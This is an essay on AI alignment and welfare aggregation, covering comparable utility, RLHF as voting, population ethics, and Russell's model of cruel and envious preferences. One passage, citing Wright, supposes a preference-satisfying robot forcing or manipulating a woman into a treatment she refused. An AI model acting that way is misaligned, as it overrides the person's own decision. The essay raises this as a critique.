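Caradonna and Raines (2026) proposed a precise test for comparability in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They call people's utilities comparable if some change to the world can serve as a shared unit for everyone's utility function. In their simplest example, one more unit of some good raises each person's utility by exactly 1, whatever else that person has. The unit doesn't have to be a physical good, since any family of changes that adds up in the same way will do. They don't claim that the numbers measure what anyone feels.

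A planner who compares people's utilities must maximise their sum if four conditions hold. The planner may use the sizes of people's gains and losses, but not their absolute levels of utility. The ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those outcomes. The planner treats people alike. The planner also prefers any outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

To see why these conditions lead to a sum, suppose Alice gains 5 from X instead of Y, and Bob loses 5. Only gains and losses matter, so we can choose each person's zero so that X gives Alice 5 and Bob 0, while Y gives Alice 0 and Bob 5. The outcomes now differ only in who gets the 5, so an impartial planner must rank them equally. If Alice gained 6, the planner would have to prefer X. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this argument needs no lotteries, and its equal weights come from the requirement to treat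 people alike.

The theory gives no answer in some of the hardest conflicts. If Alice and Bob are dividing a cake and nothing else is at stake, no change benefits both of them, so no common unit exists. In other cases, more than one unit is possible. For people choosing among lotteries over money prizes, Caradonna and Raines show that one choice of unit leads to Harsanyi's weighted sum and another to utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A third leads to the Nash rule, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. In the example of Alice and Bob, the Nash rule selects Y because its product is 4 × 3 = 12, compared with 10 × 1 = 10 for the alternative.

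Raw and rescaled sums can therefore both pass the test but lead to different plans, so someone still has to choose the unit. The test does exclude some tempting choices. In one example with three households, a standard money measure of welfare has no common unit. Adding it up favours one tax reform, while adding up utilities in a valid common unit favours another that raises the same revenue.

### When machines count votes instead

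Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a single scoring model to everyone's comparisons. Halpern and Micha (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when these people disagree, fitting the model becomes a way of aggregating their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others, regardless of how strongly they prefer it.

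Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information lowers the utility of each of 80 richer students by 1 unit and raises that of each of 20 poorer students by 10. Including it increases total utility by 120, but 80 per cent of the comparisons go against it.

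If the poorer students gained only 0.1 each, the comparisons would be the same, but the sum would favour leaving the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot always identify the option with the highest average utility. The ranking from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility in some cases, such as when disagreement acts like random noise that affects every option in the same way. People also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the risks of RLHF, along with the loss of rare but important minority preferences.

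In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues compared pooled training with an explicit utilitarian rule in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They used data from four earlier projects in which people chose which patient should get a kidney, where to send surplus food, whom to save in trolley problems, or which chatbot answer was better. They assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a patient's years of waiting, and estimated the weights from that person's choices. Total utility is then also a weighted sum of these features, so finding the policy that maximises it is a linear optimisation problem. They measured each person's gain or loss relative to a machine that chooses at random.

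In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, both the utilitarian rule and pooled training left some people worse off than random choice would have. Setting a floor on each person's utility prevented this but lowered average utility. The floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it, so a machine that guarantees one may not be able to weight people equally.

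The researchers also tested a rule that picks a person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, but the rule ignores how strongly people feel. It lost 15.7 per cent of the achievable total utility in the kidney data, 26.0 per cent in the chatbot data, 31.0 per cent in the food data and 41.8 per cent in the trolley data. In theory it can lose almost all of it, if a few people care a great deal and a nearly indifferent majority wants something else.

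These figures depend on how the researchers set each person's scale. Their model gives larger utilities to people who choose more consistently, so careful choosers count as caring more. The participants in the kidney study were also judging what should happen to other people, so "utility" there measures agreement with the participants' opinions, not the patients' welfare. The assumption of weighted sums seems less worrying. A more flexible model predicted choices better on both of the researchers' measures only in the kidney data, where the simpler model's decisions lost about 1 per cent of total utility.

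### Total or average?

For a fixed population, total and average utility rank outcomes in the same way, because the average is the total divided by a constant. The rankings can differ when the number of people varies. For example, 1,000 billion people with a utility of 1 each have a higher total than 10 billion people with a utility of 80 each (1,000 billion versus 800 billion), but a lower average.

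The zero point also matters when populations differ in size. Subtracting 1 from everyone's utility changes nobody's preferences, and in a fixed population it changes no decision. But here it changes the totals to 790 billion for the smaller population and 0 for the larger one, which reverses the ranking. Comparing totals therefore requires a meaningful zero, usually a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and preferences among possible lives don't determine which life that is.

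The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 for adjusting the population until total happiness is as large as possible. This position, called the total view, doesn't call for endless growth, because at some point everyone would be starving. In 1984, Derek Parfit showed that, if resources allow, the total view ranks a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Doubling a very happy population while making everyone slightly less happy raises the total, so the total view counts the change as an improvement, and the step can be repeated. If each step takes a tenth off everyone's utility, 42 steps bring it from 80 to just below 1.

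The average view avoids it but arguably has worse results. Adding 10 billion people at 70 to 10 billion at 80 lowers the average to 75. Adding 100 million people in agony, at −100, instead lowers it only to about 78, so on the average view it is better to add the people in agony.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes a compromise called critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a constant c from each person's utility before adding. If c is 5, the 1,000 billion people at 1 contribute −4 each, so the smaller population is better. But adding 100 people at 1 then lowers the total by 400, while adding one person at −100 lowers it by only 105. On this view too, creating someone in agony can be better than creating people whose lives are worth living.

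### Missing axioms, or too many?

Russell suspects on page 225 that "we are missing some fundamental axioms" for comparing populations of different sizes, like the axioms that define rational preferences for one person. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that point to a different problem: the principles most people would accept already contradict each other. Eckersley (2019) presents several of them in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, which Russell cites in an endnote. The simplest has four conditions:

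- Some very happy, perfectly equal population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone better off while adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- If a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, a population of the same size in which everyone is equal, and slightly better off than the worst-off were, is at least as good.
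- Of two populations of the same size, a perfectly equal one is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

Suppose the very happy population in the first condition is 10 billion people at 80. By the second condition, raising them all to 81 and adding an enormous number of people at 1 makes the outcome no worse. By the third, if we add enough people, a population of the same total size with everyone at 2 is at least as good. By the fourth, having everyone at 3 is better still. So an enormous population at 3 is better than 10 billion people at 80, which contradicts the first condition.

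Every complete ranking of populations must therefore violate at least one condition. The total view violates the first, and the average and critical-level views violate the second. Adding another axiom can't remove the contradiction, but it might help people decide which condition to abandon.

Eckersley argues that learning preferences from people does not solve the problem for AI. The theorem applies to any learned objective that is a complete ranking, and people asked to compare two options at a time may endorse every step of the cycle. He also worries that pooling the preferences of people alive today could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". That concern applies to Russell's proposal, because people who may never exist have no preferences for a machine to learn.

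Extending Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle the matter either. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) generalises it to populations that may be infinite, with weaker assumptions about rationality, and in the finite case the planner still maximises expected total utility. To apply such a result to choices about who exists, one could list everyone who might ever live and give each a utility for every outcome, including those in which they are never born. The sum gives the total view if never being born counts as 0, and the critical-level view with c at 5 if it counts as 5. Preferences in Russell's sense can't supply this number, because they are a person's comparisons between lives they might lead.

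### Acting without an answer

Some philosophers propose handling moral uncertainty by giving each moral theory a probability and maximising expected moral value. Russell doubts that moral theories have probabilities the way tomorrow's weather does. Even if they do, the theories must be put on a common scale, which raises the same problem as comparing Alice's utility with Bob's.

Suppose a machine gives the total view a probability of 1 per cent and the average view 99 per cent, and counts totals in billions. The 10 billion people at 80 score 0.01 × 800 + 0.99 × 80 = 87.2, and the 1,000 billion at 1 score about 11. But 10,000 billion people at 1 would score about 101 and win, because totals can grow without limit while averages here are bounded. If the machine counted totals in millions, even the 1,000 billion would win. Eckersley points out that, in general, weighting theories still requires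 an exchange rate between them and doesn't escape the impossibility results.

He prefers to build the uncertainty into the machine's objective, so that the machine treats some comparisons as undecided. In a cycle like the one above, it must leave at least two comparisons open. It could instead assign probabilities to which outcome is better. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 100 per cent, and one or more of them must be at least 25 per cent. When the machine is uncertain which outcome is better, it could ask people what to do, which fits Russell's principle that machines should be uncertain about human preferences.

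Russell writes on page 226 that people have to work out "which moral theory avoids unacceptable consequences" before they make such momentous decisions or entrust them to machines. If all four conditions seem compelling, no theory will meet that standard, and people will have to decide which consequence to accept. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these choices into a machine while there is so little agreement. Russell expects people to ask AI systems for help with climate change, and some climate policies would limit or reduce the population. Waiting would still have consequences, because rejecting those policies also affects how many people are born.

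## Cruel and envious preferences, and the case against summing preferences

Even if everyone's utilities are measured on a common scale, a machine has to decide how to treat preferences about other people. Alice may want Bob to flourish or to suffer, and a machine that simply adds up utilities counts either wish. Russell presents a small model of such preferences on pages 228–231 of *Human Compatible*.

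### Why the kind person gets less

Russell splits a person's preferences into two parts. One concerns intrinsic well-being, meaning how well the person's own life goes in matters such as shelter, warmth and safety. The other concerns the well-being of other people. In a world containing only Alice and Bob,

UA = wA + CAB·wB

UB = wB + CBA·wA

where wA and wB are their levels of intrinsic well-being. The caring factor CAB is the amount by which Alice's utility rises or falls with each unit of Bob's well-being, and CBA is the same for Bob's concern for Alice. Adding the two lines gives

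UA + UB = (1 + CBA)·wA + (1 + CAB)·wB

Each person's well-being therefore gets a weight of one plus the other person's caring factor. Suppose Alice is cruel, with CAB = −0.5, and Bob is kind, with CBA = 0.5. Alice's well-being then has a weight of 1.5 and Bob's only 0.5.

Russell calls a preference like Alice's negative altruism, because she gains utility purely from Bob's loss of well-being. If she were merely greedy, she would take Bob's share of the pie because she wanted more pie. Harsanyi proposed leaving negative altruism out of the sum, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Russell finds it reasonable for designers to put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" here. If the robot sets Alice's negative factor to zero, the weights become 1.5 for Alice and 1 for Bob, so Bob still counts for less even though he is kind.

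Suppose a robot divides 100 units of a resource, and each person's intrinsic well-being is the square root of their share.

| What the robot counts | Weight on Alice | Weight on Bob | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences | 1.5 | 0.5 | 90 | 10 |
| All except Alice's cruelty | 1.5 | 1 | 69 | 31 |
| Only intrinsic well-being | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Russell anticipates the complaint that this is unfair to Bob. He replies on page 229 that Bob would be "at peace with the outcome" and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, because the transfer would make him less happy overall. If Bob resented the gap, the model would need a term for resentment. Bob's attitude may seem more realistic if we imagine that Alice is his newborn daughter.

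But this reply is wrong in most versions of Russell's model. In the second row of the table, Bob's utility is about 9.7, and an equal split would raise it to 10.6. Bob generally wants more than the robot gives him because, once the robot has maximised the sum, moving a little more from Alice to Bob leaves the sum unchanged. If Alice counts as selfish, she loses by the transfer, so Bob must gain. Even a father who cared twice as much about his daughter's well-being as about his own would choose to give her 80 units, while the robot would give her 90. Bob would be content with the robot's split only in extreme cases, such as one where Alice already has everything and he wouldn't take any of it back.

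### Preferences about other people's lives

The robot gives the daughter more than her father would because it adds his concern for her to her own. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this "double counting". *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) explains Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. Dworkin thought that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences, because otherwise a person's prospects would depend partly on how much respect or affection others have for her.

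This dependence grows with the size of the group, because each person's weight is one plus the total of everyone else's caring factors towards them. If 200 people mildly dislike Bob, with a factor of −0.01 each, his weight is −1, and the robot can increase the sum by hurting him. Harsanyi's exclusion of negative altruism prevents that, but it doesn't help in a town where a majority of 1,000 people each have a caring factor of 0.002 towards one another and 0.001 towards a small minority. Leaving aside the minority's own feelings, each member of the majority has a weight of about 3 and each member of the minority has a weight of 2. Nobody wishes anyone harm, so there is nothing to exclude. Chang gives the example of a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when other whites do, and notes that Dworkin would ignore this preference too.

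The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what it should prove, because one must first decide which preferences should count. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* adds that critics doubt whether anyone can clearly separate personal from external preferences. For example, a father's wish that his daughter recover from an illness is about both her life and his own.

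Dworkin's remedy would greatly weaken the protection that Russell's proposal gives animals. Russell's machines give animals weight only through people's concern for them, and that concern is an external preference. A machine that ignored all external preferences would treat Alice and Bob equally, but it would have no reason to spare an animal suffering unless the suffering also affected some person's own life.

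### Envy, pride and positional goods

Russell thinks negative altruism comes less from sadism than from envy and from what he calls pride, the pleasure of being better off than someone else. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after the man had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes money-burning and vendetta games, experiments that economists use to study how willing people are to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

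In endnote 31, Russell adds coefficients for envy (EAB) and pride (PAB) to Alice's utility. Both multiply the gap between her well-being and Bob's:

UA = wA + CAB·wB + (EAB + PAB)·(wA − wB)

Envy and pride lower the weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being from CAB to CAB − EAB − PAB, as malice would, but they also raise the weight she gives to her own from 1 to 1 + EAB + PAB. If Alice has an envy coefficient of 0.25 and the two have no other feelings about each other, summing their preferences gives her well-being a weight of 1.25 and Bob's a weight of 0.75. If both are equally envious, the envy cancels out, because Bob loses whatever pleasure Alice gets from overtaking him.

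People value what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods partly because others have less of them. Russell's examples include a car, an Olympic medal, an education and an accent. Competition for rank is a zero-sum game, since Alice can't move up without moving Bob down. A loyal robot would still help its owner compete, and the neighbour's robot would do the same for the neighbour. If a robot instead added up the utilities of two equally envious people, raising either one's rank would not increase the total, so the robot could use the resources for something else.

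Russell points out that a robot told to ignore envy and pride would find them hard to separate from caring. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 and an envy coefficient of 0.25, so her utility is 1.25wA + 0.25wB. With a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy, it would be wA + 0.2wB. The first expression is 1.25 times the second, so Alice would make the same choices in either case, even among gambles. But removing envy leaves her caring factor at 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so Bob's weight should be 1.5 or 1.2, and the robot can't tell which from her choices.

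Part of the difficulty comes from the formula, which Russell calls "somewhat oversimplified". If Alice felt envy only when Bob was ahead, the robot could detect the change in her choices as he overtook her. Russell also notes that people usually envy visible things such as status and possessions, and don't see the hard work behind them. A robot could therefore compare how Alice reacts to Bob's new car with how she reacts to his recovery from an illness.

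Russell is also cautious about ignoring envy and pride, because they are so common that doing so could have large effects, and because they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms of self-respect and admiration for others. Some psychologists think self-esteem also depends on the standing of one's group, such as a nation or a football team. Revenge keeps members of a community in line, although Russell thinks deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. He makes no firm recommendation about envy, but hopes that living with purely altruistic machines might make people less envious.

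### What justifies the exclusion?

On page 220 Russell writes that AI researchers should not be "deciding what human preferences should be", but on page 229 he lets designers discount some of them. In the example of cruel Alice and kind Bob, setting the negative factor that Alice places on Bob's wellbeing to zero has the same effect as multiplying her actual utility by 0.8 and Bob's by 1.4 before adding. Harsanyi's theorem allows this, since it permits any weights. But the weights are then equal only if they are applied to utilities that the designers have already edited.

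Russell could say that the exclusion itself reflects what people want, since most people would rather live among robots that ignore malice. But then the victims' protection would depend on how many people are malicious. Chang reports a better argument from Dworkin. Utilitarianism starts from the premise that everyone's preferences count equally, and that premise is itself a reason to reject a Nazi's preference that Jews' preferences count for less. This argument works well against racist preferences but less well against envy, because Bob's envious neighbour needn't think that Bob's preferences matter less than anyone else's. The argument also treats equality as a moral principle that holds whatever people prefer.

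The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting every preference, including cruel ones. He accepted that a sufficiently intense Nazi desire would outweigh the victims' suffering, but he thought no real desire was that intense. Chang replies that enough Nazis could make up for the lack of intensity. For the same reason, Chang thinks one must exclude such preferences completely rather than discount them.

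The exclusion also requires more information than a ranking of futures provides. Amartya Sen compared two government policies toward a rich person and a poor one, with each person's utility the same under both. One policy takes money from the rich person and gives it to the poor one. The other lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. A machine given only the utilities must treat the policies as equally good. To rank the first higher, it needs information about why people want things, and it must treat some reasons as better than others.

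### Rights, procedures and participation

John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, asks why a preference utilitarian wouldn't feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators wanted it. Harsanyi's exclusion covers spectators who want the Christians to suffer, but not those who want an exciting afternoon and would enjoy a convincing fake just as much, because theirs is an ordinary selfish preference. If a life is worth a million units of utility and each spectator gains 10, a crowd of more than 100,000 outweighs one life.

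Russell could answer, as he does about organ theft, that such a policy would make everyone insecure. But people outside a small, despised group might not feel threatened. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* describes a more basic complaint about adding up benefits across people. Going to the dentist is sensible because the person who suffers today benefits later, whereas the Christians suffer for the spectators' enjoyment and get nothing in return.

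Tasioulas also says that Russell barely acknowledges how contestable preference utilitarianism is. That is unfair, since Russell discusses objections to utilitarianism for several pages in chapter 9 and calls equal weighting only "one plausible answer". Tasioulas's other objections don't depend on this charge. He points out that many preferences reflect prejudice or false information, or are adaptations to oppression. If Alice has learned to want little because she has never been allowed more, a robot that satisfies her preferences will give her little. She is neither cruel nor envious, so Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't help her. His appeal to deeper preferences might help her, but only if she has such preferences.

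Tasioulas proposes an ethics with three features. The first is a plurality of values that don't reduce to one scale. Teaching might suit someone better than surgery without being the best career for her, and several careers might each be no worse than any other. The second is concern for procedures as well as outcomes. Accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, but a criminal sentenced by a robot loses something even if the sentence is fair, because a robot isn't a fellow citizen who can answer for the decision. The third is participation. A drug in the water supply could make everyone content, but he thinks a good life consists of successfully doing worthwhile things, and democracy requires citizens to take part in governing themselves.

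Russell's notion of preference is wide enough to cover much of this. If people want human judges, a robot that satisfies their preferences will leave sentencing to humans. Most people would also reject a future of drugged contentment if they saw it in advance. The remaining disagreement is about cases where people don't care about a procedure or have given up wanting a say. Tasioulas thinks these people still lose something, and Russell's first principle doesn't count the loss. In a later essay, *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, Tasioulas adds that a plurality of values makes it more pressing to ask whose decision will prevail.

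In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) makes a related objection based on Kant's ethics. Suppose Alice refuses a painful treatment out of fear, although she knows it would be best for her. Wright worries that a robot built to satisfy preferences would conclude that she really wants the treatment, and would force or manipulate her into having it. Russell's robot might accept her refusal, as it might accept Harriet's right to risk her life on Everest, but it would do so because she dislikes being manipulated. Wright thinks it should respect her decision first and help her overcome her fear second.

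### Incomplete preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the idea that each person has a complete ranking of outcomes that a machine could combine with other people's. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better. The two aren't equally good in the usual sense either, because adding 100 dollars to one wouldn't decide her choice. Experiments they cite have found such gaps in people's real preferences.

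The usual ways of collecting data hide these gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally make people pick one of two answers and don't let them say that the answers are incomparable. A rational person can then look inconsistent. Russell's machines are uncertain about what Alice wants and can learn by asking her, but more questions won't reveal a preference between two options if she doesn't have one.

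Incomplete preferences can still be summed, but Russell loses the guarantee that the sum will always rank one option above another or rank them equally. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, moving scores 2 and 8, and Alice would accept any weight on freedom between 40 and 60 per cent. As that weight rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the value of staying to her rises from 4.4 to 5.6 and the value of moving falls from 5.6 to 4.4. If Bob gains 2 from her staying, the total is higher for staying at every weight she accepts. If he gains 0.5, the total is higher for staying at some weights and for moving at others, so the robot can't use it to choose between them. The 2019 extension of Harsanyi's theorem to infinite populations doesn't require complete preferences either.

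Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from more basic values, such as honesty, beauty and health. A machine may not be able to tell from someone's past choices what she would want in a new situation unless it understands her reasons. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that current training methods treat people's preferences, and the values behind them, as uniform and unchanging. Russell could accept most of this as advice on how to predict preferences. It becomes an objection to his theory when a preference conflicts with the person's own values, because the machine must then choose which to follow.

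### Negotiated rules instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a machine maximising humanity's total utility would be unworkable even if everyone had complete and comparable preferences. It would face the same problem as central planners, who cannot gather and process enough information to run a whole economy well. They also think no company or government able to build an impartial machine would have an incentive to do so. This objection resembles Russell's Somalia problem, but concerns developers as well as buyers.

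The first objection is weaker against Russell's proposal than against the single all-powerful planner they describe. Russell imagines many robots, which can coordinate and follow rules when calculation is too hard. If decentralised markets serve people better than central planning, the robots have a reason to leave markets alone. The second objection is harder to answer, because the market for robots that favour their owners already gives developers a reason not to build impartial ones.

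Their alternative is contractualism, the view that rules are right if people could fairly agree to them or could not reasonably reject them. People would negotiate different standards for different machines. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a household assistant would serve its owner without harming others. A machine wouldn't need to know everyone's utility function, and people could agree on a rule without agreeing on why it was good. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also argues for a contractualist approach, one that allows for limited resources.

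*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer proposals that maximize the sum of utilities or their product. Maximizing the product is the Nash rule, which the researchers treat as contractualist. In one scenario, three equally large groups could save money on medical visits. One proposal saved two groups $101 each and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The first has the larger sum, $203 to $153, but the second has the larger product. When the two rules favored different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

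This is weaker evidence against Russell than it seems. Moore and colleagues asked for the "best compromise", which may encourage people to choose an equal split. They also treated dollars, days and years as utilities. If each group's utility is the square root of its savings, the equal proposal also has the larger sum, 21.4 to 21.1. The rules disagreed in only about 17 per cent of the scenarios the researchers generated at random.

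Russell offers a reply for people who reject utilitarianism. In endnote 28, which he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, he writes that people's utilities can include their moral views. Someone who dislikes severe inequality gets less utility from an unequal outcome, and the sum reflects this without the designer having to decide whether she is right. But her moral conviction then counts as just another preference, so its influence depends on how strongly she feels and how many others agree. Such moral preferences are also largely about other people's lives, so Russell can't use this reply if he adopts Dworkin's remedy. He adds that his approach doesn't require any one theory to have much influence on outcomes for people who reject it, but an ordinary sum allows such influence. For example, the preferences of a large majority that disapproves of homosexuality on moral grounds could outweigh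 those of gay people.

Russell's other reply is that any rule makes trade-offs. Telling a car to obey the speed limit doesn't settle how low the limit should be, and pedestrians and drivers may disagree. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes a similar point about incomplete preferences: the norms for a role can also leave two options incomparable. An assistant that should be both kind and honest will sometimes have to choose between the two. These replies show that contractualists need a way to settle conflicts, but not that they have to use a sum. Russell's first principle doesn't require a sum either. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites a position paper he co-wrote with Vincent Conitzer and others, arguing that social choice theory should guide AI alignment when people's feedback differs. Summing utilities is only one of the methods this field studies.

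Contractualism is weakest when people can't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines could follow the rules people would agree to if they negotiated. But the result of a negotiation depends on what each side gets if it fails. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, both value each unit equally, and without a deal Alice gets 40 and Bob gets nothing. Applying the Nash rule to their gains over these fallbacks gives Alice 70 and Bob 30. We can't call this split fair without first showing that the fallbacks were fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise the need for a fair starting point but leave open how to define one.

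They also suggest that people who disagree could each use their own machine when it has little effect on others. That is reasonable for choosing music, but when the effects on others are large, separate machines bring back the problems of loyal AI. In those cases, they hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) instead calls for a non-negotiable minimum and accepts that this would rule out "a vast array of actual human preferences". Such a minimum could protect the Christians however large the crowd was, but someone would have to decide what it contained, and the people whose preferences it excluded might never agree to it.
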